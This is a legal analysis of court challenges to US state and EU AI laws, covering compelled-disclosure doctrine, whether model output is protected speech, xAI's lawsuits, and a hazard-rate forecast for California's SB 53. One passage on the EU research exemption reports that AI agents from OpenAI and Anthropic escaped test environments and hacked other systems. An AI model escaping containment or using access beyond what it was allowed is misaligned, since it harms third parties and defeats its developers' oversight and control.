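States that required businesses to disclose facts about their products could usually expect courts to apply the lenient Zauderer test until *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that less certain. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled against the notice 5–4, saying that it concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own and that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or uncontroversial facts about products, but any business could now argue that its subject was too controversial for the lenient test.

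In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled for X against a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar content. The state would publish the reports, but the law didn't make companies change their policies. The trial judge had accepted the law under Zauderer. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny instead, holding that the reports weren't commercial speech because they proposed no sale and made companies take positions on political controversies. However, Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the judges suggested a state could still require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

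The controversy can be scientific as well as political. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. It later rejected required cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a law requiring developers to warn of one would probably lose in court.

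California's SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and reach their own conclusions, so they never have to repeat a warning or opinion written by the state. That may not protect it from challenge, because social media companies won against a California law that also let them write their own answers. In that law, the state had chosen the disputed categories and made companies take a position on each. SB 53 similarly defines "catastrophic risk" and requires developers to explain how they would recognize a model that poses one.

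Suppose a law requires a developer to report how many hours outside experts spent testing a model for help with biological weapons. An auditor could check that number. If the law instead requires the developer to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer has to decide what "acceptable" means and defend its answer in public. The second requirement falls outside Zauderer because the answer isn't purely factual. It may also make the company criticize its own product, and Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges are warier of such disclosures.

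The state also has to show that the disclosure is commercial speech. That is fairly easy for a model on the market, since buyers may want to compare how developers test their products. It is harder for a model that a company uses only internally, because nobody is buying it. SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use therefore have a weak link to commerce, although they go to the state rather than the public.

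Even duties to disclose plain facts can be challenged. Some judges and businesses want to limit Zauderer to laws that correct misleading advertising. This is a minority view, but the judge in xAI's case over training-data summaries applied the stricter Central Hudson test partly because the law had so little to do with deception.

### Free speech as a tool of deregulation

The legal scholar Amanda Shanor argued in *The New Lochner* (2016) that companies were turning free-speech law into a tool of deregulation. Her title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Courts used similar reasoning against many economic laws until the 1930s. Shanor warned that because nearly all business involves communication, a court that protects every communication as speech could review nearly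 any regulation. Her concern is especially relevant to AI companies, whose main product is often text.

One reply is that the Constitution expressly protects speech but not a general freedom of contract, so judges who enforce free speech aren't inventing a right. Commercial speech protection also began as a win for consumers. In 1976 a consumer group persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, which had made it hard to shop around. An official could also use a disclosure law to pressure companies over lawful speech, as X accused California of doing.

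This reply works well for laws that demand opinions but less well for laws that demand facts, because the 1976 decision relied heavily on buyers' interest in information, and a factual disclosure gives them more of it.

### Reports, audits and trade secrets

A company has fewer grounds to object to a report that only a regulator reads. In 2011 an investment manager tried to avoid giving the SEC a list of its holdings. The D.C. Circuit upheld the duty to file with the agency, comparing the filing to the many other reports that a government needs to do its work.

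Confidentiality doesn't always protect a law from challenge, however. The risk reports required by California's design code would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, but the Ninth Circuit still blocked the requirement because it compelled companies to state opinions. A duty to report incidents is safer because the reports mostly describe what happened and when. A corporation also can't refuse to report by claiming the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. Under Amodei's outline, companies would also tell the public about serious incidents attributed to a model. That duty would be somewhat easier to challenge, because deciding that the model caused an incident can require judgment.

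Audit requirements may be open to challenge when they expose trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to EPA's use and disclosure of its research data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. EPA could owe compensation for disclosing data that Monsanto had submitted while the law promised confidentiality. It owed nothing for data submitted when the law didn't promise this, because Monsanto had known the terms and chosen to seek approval anyway.

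Cigarette makers won more in 2002, when the First Circuit blocked a Massachusetts law that required them to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. The court found that publication would have destroyed the value of the recipes. The state AI laws avoid most of this risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Illinois auditors see the unredacted documents, but a company that already shows its secrets to contractors under confidentiality agreements can't easily argue that showing them to an auditor on similar terms makes them worthless.

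A developer could also call the audit an unreasonable search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners overturned a rule that let police inspect guest registers on demand, because an owner who refused could not get a neutral review before facing a penalty. The Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated enough for looser search rules: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

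Evaluators with employee-like access would see far more than a hotel register contains. Parekh compares them to the examiners who work inside banks, but AI developers, unlike banks, don't need a government charter to operate. The argument that this access is an unlawful search would be much weaker if a company could ask a judge to review a particular demand before facing a penalty for refusing it.

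### Are a model's outputs protected speech?

Laws that limit what a model may say face the most basic dispute, which is over whether AI output is protected speech. In a Volokh Conspiracy post introducing their *Journal of Free Speech Law* article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson lean toward protecting it. They accept that a model has no constitutional rights, but say its creators may have speech rights in its output and its users have a right to listen. They consider the users' right more important.

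In a paper for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, Corbin Barthold similarly argues that the public has a right to receive AI outputs and that most current proposals to restrict them would fail strict scrutiny. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which are much broader than a ban on instructions for making nerve gas.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that no one with speech rights is speaking when a language model produces text. A video game designer uses software to tell a particular story, but the developer of a language model wants it to be able to produce almost any statement. Most answers concern things the developer never considered, and some express opinions the developer would reject. Users aren't speaking through the model either, because they ask questions to hear something new. A company's rights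 derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company isn't either.

Salib also argues that developers can hardly use a model to express a specific message, because they don't write its weights by hand and can't read them well enough to predict its answers. A reply on the legal affairs site Lawfare compares AI companies to newspapers. A developer shapes a model by choosing its training data and fine-tuning it with human feedback, much as a publisher sets an editorial direction without writing every article. Salib's technical argument will weaken as developers get better at controlling what their models say.

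Salib and Barthold disagree less about users' rights than their main dispute suggests. Salib agrees that people have a protected interest in hearing AI outputs and using them to write and think, but he expects courts to apply intermediate or weaker scrutiny to laws that burden that interest, while Barthold expects strict scrutiny. There is precedent for protecting listeners even if the speaker has no rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it.

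Judges haven't settled whether an AI system's decisions and output count as speech. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI system decide what to remove. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

A ban on detailed weapons instructions might survive even strict scrutiny, because a state has a compelling interest in preventing mass killing. Salib concedes that some narrow laws could meet that standard, but he objects that an effective safety law has to apply well before a catastrophe, while the strictest speech tests favor laws that apply only when harm is close. A legislature also couldn't just copy existing criminal law, because federal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher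 intends or knows that it will help a crime, and a developer usually doesn't know about the individual conversation.

### Testing and permission to train

A duty to test a model mostly regulates what a company does, but the speech argument becomes stronger if the company can't release the model until an official approves it. Such a rule resembles a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government license to publish it. A federal trial judge held that his code was speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed about source code, which programmers can read, but not about object code, which only a machine runs. The panel's opinion set no binding precedent because the court withdrew it so the case could be reheard. The government also loosened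 its rules.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, because nobody can read weights as a message. If a court held that weights are protected too, they think an approval system could still survive as an administrative licensing scheme. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, allows such a scheme if the censor decides quickly, bears the burden of proof and promptly goes to court to justify a refusal. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

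An order to stop a training run has a weaker link to speech than a ban on release, because nobody is reading the model's output yet. A developer would still cite *Sorrell*, in which the Supreme Court described the creation of information as speech. The developer's better argument would probably be that the agency lacked the power to issue the order. Under the major questions doctrine, applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a federal agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. An order to stop a billion-dollar training run would very likely need such authorization, so an agency shouldn't rely on an old statute about communications or trade.

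A new federal statute could solve that problem, but a developer could still challenge an individual order by arguing that the agency ignored evidence or gave poor reasons. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. After losing a few such cases, an agency might stop using its power, much as NHTSA turned from new safety standards to recalls. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be easier to defend because the law would set its initial length, and the agency would mainly have to show that a new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones.

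That phrase, like "unacceptable risk", is also open to a vagueness challenge. A law is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts tolerate more vagueness in ordinary business regulation, where companies can hire lawyers and ask the agency what a term means. They have long applied standards such as "reasonable care". They are stricter when a law affects speech, as the Ninth Circuit was with the design code. A vague duty to publish is therefore more open to challenge than an equally vague duty to secure model weights.

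### State laws and interstate commerce

State laws can also be challenged under the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce. Developers sell the same model across the country, so a rule in California may change what people use in Ohio. The two sides disagree about how much of the limit on undue burdens survived the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

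California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small stalls, and most of the farms affected were in other states. The Court upheld the law. No justice accepted the producers' argument that a state law is automatically invalid if in practice it controls business elsewhere. The justices disagreed about the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

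Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, emphasizes what remains of the Pike test. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) notes that six justices wanted to keep the test. It argues that laws like New York's RAISE Act impose large costs outside the state for doubtful safety benefits, and that developers have few ways to avoid them. A pork producer can raise some pigs separately for California or stop selling there, but the developer of an open model can't stop another company from offering it in New York. The paper also cites a 2025 Eighth Circuit decision that struck down a Minnesota law controlling the price of out-of-state drug sales.

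Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, calls this argument "legally meritless" as applied to the best-known state AI laws. He reads Ross to mean that a state law is generally safe from this kind of challenge unless it deliberately favors local businesses, which these laws don't. Pike concerned a rule that made a grower pack cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court expressly distinguished that rule from safety legislation. Bullock expects courts to leave the policy judgment of whether the RAISE Act makes anyone safer to New York's legislature.

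Bullock's prediction is probably better, but Ross isn't as favorable to states as he suggests. Only four justices found the burden on pork producers insufficient, in a part of the opinion that a majority didn't join, though Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority made that finding. Justice Barrett thought the burden was substantial but voted for California because she saw no way to weigh money against a moral interest in the treatment of pigs. AI safety laws aim to prevent deaths and financial losses, which a judge might find easier to compare with the cost of compliance.

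A duty to publish a safety framework costs the covered companies little, and the revenue threshold exempts most of the startups that a16z worries about. Duties that affect training are more open to challenge. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Kevin Frazier argues that a developer can't train a separate model for each state, so one state's training rule applies everywhere in practice.

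In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York internet law partly because publishers couldn't tell where their readers were. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out that online companies can now adjust features by location. The court's reasoning no longer helps a developer that can switch off a feature in one state, but it still offers some help if another state tries to block a training run in Texas.

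### Challenges in the European Union

A company can't challenge the EU's AI Act the way NetChoice challenges state laws. The EU treaties allow companies two months, plus a short allowance for distance, to ask the EU's courts to annul a measure. For the AI Act, that period ended in October 2024, before any of its duties applied.

A developer that sued in time would also have needed to show that the Act concerned it individually, meaning that the Act singled it out almost as if by name. The EU's highest court defined that requirement in *Plaumann* (1963), when it rejected a German clementine importer's case because anyone could enter the same business. The AI Act's rules for the most powerful models cover few developers, but others could start making such models, so belonging to that group wouldn't have been enough.

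A developer therefore has to wait for a decision addressed to it, such as a fine or an order restricting a model. It then has two months to sue and can argue that the part of the Act behind the decision is itself invalid. Amazon tried this under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after the Commission placed its store under the strictest rules. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025. It accepted that the rules interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business but found the interference justified.

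Procedural arguments can be more successful. In September 2025, Meta and TikTok persuaded the same court to annul the Commission's decisions on the supervision fees they owed under that law, because the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the mistake.

Developers can also bring a case in a national court, which may ask the EU's highest court whether part of the AI Act is valid. That route is less useful for general-purpose models, because the Commission itself enforces the duties that apply to them. EU litigation is therefore more likely to cancel or reduce particular penalties than to remove a duty for the whole industry. Appealing a fine also carries some risk, since the EU's courts can increase it.

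## The lawsuits over AI laws so far

By early December 2026, at least six disputes over state laws on AI or algorithms had reached federal court. Trial judges had issued final rulings in only two, so most of the evidence comes from early decisions on whether to block a law while a case continues. Elon Musk's companies brought or joined suits in five of the six. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sue in their own names in any of them.

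### Bans on deepfakes and "nudified" images

In September 2024 California's governor signed two laws against deceptive AI-made election content. AB 2839 let people sue over such content distributed close to an election, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued the same day. Musk's social network X, the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later brought their own challenges.

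The trial judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* blocked most of AB 2839 two weeks after Kohls sued, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". Satirists could avoid liability by labeling their work, but the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge ruled for the challengers on both laws, holding that AB 2839 violates the First Amendment and that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, preempts AB 2655. Both laws are still in the code, but California can't enforce them against the challengers. A third law, which makes political committees label AI-altered ads, wasn't part of the case.

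Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where he and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged a 2023 law against election deepfakes. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law. The judges held that Franson had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026), and that Kohls lacked standing (Moreno, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*, 2026). These grounds were largely unrelated to whether the law violates free speech. X had filed its own suit against the law in 2025.

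Delay also hurt Musk's AI company, xAI, when it challenged another Minnesota law. The state's ban on "nudification" requires website operators and software developers to prevent users from turning a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image that shows intimate body parts. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), xAI argued in its complaint that a company can be liable even if it didn't know what a user was doing.

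Minnesota's ban on AI nudification became law on May 7, 2026, and took effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27, 81 days after enactment, and asked for an injunction two days later. The trial judge refused emergency relief on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He wrote that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

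The company then asked him to suspend the law during its appeal, and he refused that too (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted xAI the injunction he had denied. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Carmenaty, 2026, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*).

An appeals court normally grants such an order only if it thinks the company has a reasonable chance of winning, so this is bad news for Minnesota. But the judges didn't explain the order, so other judges have no reasoning to follow, and nobody outside the court can tell whether they doubted the law itself or just thought that 81 days wasn't a long delay.

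The ban may also still apply to companies other than xAI. xAI had asked only for an order barring enforcement against itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), and federal judges may no longer issue injunctions broader than the parties need. The attorney general can therefore probably still sue the maker of any other nudification app, although MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the whole law as on hold. A forecaster should record an exemption for xAI alone and count the days the ban is out of force for xAI starting on October 2.

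xAI had a business reason to seek the order even if it eventually loses. It had told the trial judge that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, MPR News reports. The company also says that it already forbids nudified images of real people and has built protections against them, so its main worry may be liability for users who get around those protections.

### California's training-data law

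California's AB 2013 makes AI developers publish information about their own products, whereas a ban on certain images limits speech directly. Of the challenged laws, AB 2013 is the most similar to SB 53, and the case against it could affect all the state AI safety laws.

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system offered to Californians. The summary has to cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition, and its justice department has asked for money to do so, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

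xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the duty began. It claims that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without payment, and is too vague. The judge denied a preliminary injunction in March 2026, mostly because of missing evidence. He objected to the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", in words that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) adds that he found the record too undeveloped to decide the vagueness claim in xAI's favor.

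When he said there was a "distinct possibility" of xAI winning, he was contrasting that with the likelihood of winning that a preliminary injunction requires. A company with better evidence might show that likelihood.

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) identifies one real strength in the trade-secret claim. The law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the legislature passed it, so developers couldn't have known that they would have to describe the data. That puts them in a better position than Monsanto was in for the research it submitted to EPA without a promise of confidentiality. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries without suing, and xAI itself has posted one that lists broad groups such as public internet data. If California accepts summaries this general, xAI will struggle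 to explain why its own must reveal anything valuable.

California's lawyers now stress that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions. That argument helps the state's case, but it could limit how the state enforces the law later. If a court upholds AB 2013 because a few general sentences are enough to comply, the attorney general will struggle to demand the names of particular datasets later. Whether that would count as erosion is debatable, because the statute never specified how detailed a high-level summary must be.

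The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The trial judge has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over, and the duty to publish remains in force.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013, while California wants the lenient test for factual disclosures. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would endanger those laws much less, partly because they let developers redact trade secrets.

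Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief against xAI, thinks the judges are likely to favor California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another opponent of the suit, puts xAI's chances at "probably pretty low". Both have reasons to sound confident, but also to raise the alarm. The judges could affirm the March ruling just because xAI hadn't produced enough evidence, which would leave most of the free-speech question open.

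Two other disclosure cases suggest that California has a good chance. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the National Retail Federation's challenge to a state law that makes stores tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The judge applied the lenient test because the required notice was factual and uncontroversial.

The other case, over California's climate-disclosure laws, may be more useful for forecasting challenges to AI laws. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The training-data summary required by AB 2013 resembles a report on a company's own emissions, since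 the developer describes what it has already done. SB 53's framework, in which a developer explains how it judges catastrophic risk, looks more like the blocked financial-risk report. California could therefore win the AB 2013 appeal without making SB 53 much safer from legal challenge.

### How much the lawsuit caused in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act was weakened much more than the laws in California and Minnesota, although no court ruled on whether it was valid. The 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

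xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Its complaint made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and argued that developing a model is itself an "expressive act". Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case against the state. The department concentrated on an exemption for AI tools that increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, which it said violated equal protection, LexisNexis (2026) reports. The parties then agreed to put the case on hold. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act with a narrower one.

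The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, counts this as the first win for the Justice Department's new AI task force. The timing supports that view, since Governor Polis signed the new law only 35 days after xAI sued. But when he signed the original act in 2024, he listed his reservations in a letter and urged legislators to improve it. In August 2025 they postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026, which gave them one more regular session to rewrite it. That session ended in mid-May, so they had a strong reason to act when they did even without a lawsuit.

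The chance that the suit caused Colorado to narrow the act in 2026 depends on how likely the state was to do so anyway. Suppose the chance of narrowing was 70 percent without the suit and 85 percent with it. If the suit could only make narrowing more likely, the chance that it caused the narrowing is (85 − 70) / 85, or about 18 percent. If the chance of narrowing without the suit was only 40 percent, the result would be about 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but two years of pressure from the governor make 70 percent more plausible than 40.

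The suit may have affected what legislators removed more than whether they acted. A pending federal case gives opponents of a duty another reason to remove it rather than clarify it. Testing this would require comparing drafts and committee records from before and after April 9. Until someone does, a forecaster should treat Colorado's retreat as having mixed causes and count it in the broad rate of litigation-related losses but not the narrow one.

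Because the case stopped so early, no judge has decided whether designing a model is protected speech. If courts accepted xAI's argument, a safety law about how developers train models could face the same strict tests as a law about what newspapers print.

### The Justice Department's task force and bills in Congress

The federal government joined the Colorado case because of an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, on grounds such as interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal rules. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges.

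The Colorado case was the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law under the order. In Minnesota the department only filed a statement of interest, arguing that the state's ban goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should issue an injunction. xAI had sued first in both cases, so the task force has so far supported a company's lawsuits more than it has chosen its own targets.

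Other parts of the order have moved slowly. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the most burdensome state laws by March 2026, and its list would trigger an FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that overrides state laws. In June the Washington Legal Foundation complained that the list was overdue and that the delay had left the FCC waiting. The Federal Trade Commission was also more than two months late with a policy statement on how federal consumer law displaces some state AI laws.

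*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws in July still mentioned Colorado's act, which the state had already repealed. If the FCC adopts a standard, states will probably cite the *Mozilla* decision, which kept the agency from barring state net neutrality laws.

In November the Justice Department announced another AI task force, but this one's job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Forecasters who count the department's challenges to state laws should keep the two groups' cases separate.

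Congress could displace state laws much faster than the courts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. A more recent House draft, from a Republican and a Democrat, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

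That wording would probably suspend the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while leaving Minnesota's nudification ban mostly intact because the ban concerns what a tool does for its users. The scorecard result would depend on the federal replacement, which might include a similar duty to publish but not Illinois's yearly audits. Companies and states would also have to argue over what "targeting" means, which could lead to a long series of cases like those over "impair" in the 1996 telecommunications law.

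If Congress doesn't pass a version by early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in a new Congress that Democrats control. The overwhelming Senate vote in 2025 shows that many Republicans also dislike a plain ban on state laws, but it is weak evidence of how they would vote on a bill that includes federal safety duties.

### No known suit over the frontier safety laws

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 is publicly known. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports no federal challenge to the California and New York laws, but thinks the Illinois law may be more open to challenge because it requires audits.

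The best evidence that developers can tolerate SB 53 is that xAI didn't sue over it, though it did sue over AB 2013, which took effect the same day. SB 53 has now been in force for 11 months, and the companies it covers have presumably done most of the work of writing a framework. They could still sue if the attorney general sought a penalty, but as far as anyone knows, he hasn't.

The lack of a suit in New York means less, because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. xAI challenged AB 2013 three days before its start date and Minnesota's ban five days before. On a similar schedule, a suit against the RAISE Act would be filed in the last week of December 2026, nine months after the governor signed the final version, so New York could use Minnesota's argument about delay.

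The framework and audit duties in Illinois's SB 315 don't start until 2028, so a company that sued over the audits now might struggle to show an urgent injury. The most serious challenge to the law, if there is one, will probably come in the second half of 2027.

### The research exemption in Europe

In the EU, the main dispute so far is over what the AI Act covers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the Act covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month.

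The Act exempts research, testing or development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. If an agent runs on an unreleased model and escapes during an internal test, a company can argue that the whole event happened before the Act applied.

One reply is that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and a hack of someone else's computer happens in the real world. But that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and these companies had meant to keep their agents contained. A stronger reply is that the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of those models, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. A company could answer that this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and covers later development work on that model.

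No EU court has decided the question. If a company persuaded a court to annul a Commission decision on this ground, the Act's text would stay the same, but the Commission would lose much of its power over the period when developers first find out what a model can do. The Commission might also accept the argument without saying so, by closing an investigation or fining a company only for conduct after release. Forecasters would find this much harder to detect than a court ruling.

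### What six disputes can tell a forecaster

| State law | Who challenged it | Main grounds | Latest result | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, election deepfakes (AB 2839 and AB 2655) | Satirists, X and Rumble | Free speech; Section 230 | Challengers won in the trial court, August 2025 | Blocked for the challengers |
| Minnesota, election deepfakes | A satirist and a legislator; X separately | Free speech | Injunction refused on appeal, February 2026 | In force |
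| New York, algorithmic pricing notices | Retail trade association | Compelled speech | Dismissed, October 2025 | In force |
| California, training-data summaries (AB 2013) | xAI | Compelled speech; trade secrets; vagueness | Injunction denied, March 2026; appeal argued in November | In force |
| Colorado, AI Act | xAI, joined by the Justice Department | Free speech; equal protection | On hold without a ruling on the merits | Replaced by a narrower law |
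| Minnesota, nudification ban | xAI | Free speech | Injunction granted during the appeal, October 2026 | Blocked, probably only for xAI |

Court orders stopped enforcement in two of the six disputes, or 33 percent. With so few cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 78 percent. Counting Colorado as a third loss raises the share to 50 percent and shifts the interval to about 12 to 88 percent. Both intervals are so wide that these cases do little to improve a forecast.

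Even those wide intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the disputes are independent and typical. Musk's companies took part in five of the disputes, so the sample partly reflects what one owner dislikes and how early his lawyers file. The sample also leaves out laws that nobody challenged. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by states in 2025, and challenged laws are probably more vulnerable than the rest.

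The three laws that courts blocked all limit what people may create or share, while both disclosure laws in the table are still in force. Older speech cases would predict this pattern, but Minnesota's election law is an exception because it also limits content and survived on grounds of delay and standing. One of the two disclosure laws is under appeal, so a single Ninth Circuit ruling could change the pattern by the time New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

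## Calculating a forecast for one AI safety duty

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and this section forecasts whether the state will still be able to enforce that duty in full on January 1, 2030. No court has ruled on SB 53, so the forecast has to start from what happened to other laws and adjust for how SB 53 differs.

The bill requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists failing to publish or update one as an example of a violation. The answer is therefore yes if, on that day, the attorney general can sue any large developer for failing to publish or update a framework on all ten topics, and can seek up to $1 million per violation.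 It is no if a court order, a written promise, an amendment or a federal law has taken away any part of that power. An injunction that a higher court lifts in 2028 doesn't make the answer no, because the question is about a single day.

### The survival formula

A forecaster gives each route to a loss an annual hazard rate, and then multiplies the chances of avoiding a loss by every route in every year:

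S(T) = ∏(1 − h)

S(T) is the chance that the duty survives for T years, h is the hazard for one route in one year, and ∏ means the product of all the terms. The hazards in this table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Annual hazards | Survival per year | Survival over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling 4%, legislative retreat 5%, federal preemption 10% | 82.1% | 55% |
| The same, with preemption at 5% | 86.6% | 65% |
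| The same as the first row, with no risk from courts | 85.5% | 62.5% |

In the first row, the duty survives one year with probability 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.821, and three years with probability 0.821^3 = 0.55. Halving the risk from Congress raises the duty's chance of survival more than removing the risk from courts. A forecaster who follows only the lawsuits could therefore miss the largest risk.

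The chance of losing the duty within three years is 45 percent. Adding the hazards gives 19 percent a year, or 57 percent over three years, which is too high because it counts the same duty as lost more than once.

### Estimating the three risks

The duty will be lost in court only if someone challenges it, a judge blocks or narrows it, and that ruling lasts until January 2030.

Challengers sued over 21 percent of major federal rules. The chance of a suit over SB 53 is probably higher, perhaps 30 percent. xAI has already sued over three other state AI laws, the Justice Department has a task force to challenge such laws, and the first company to face a penalty under SB 53 would have a reason to contest it. But SB 53 has been in force for 11 months without a known suit.

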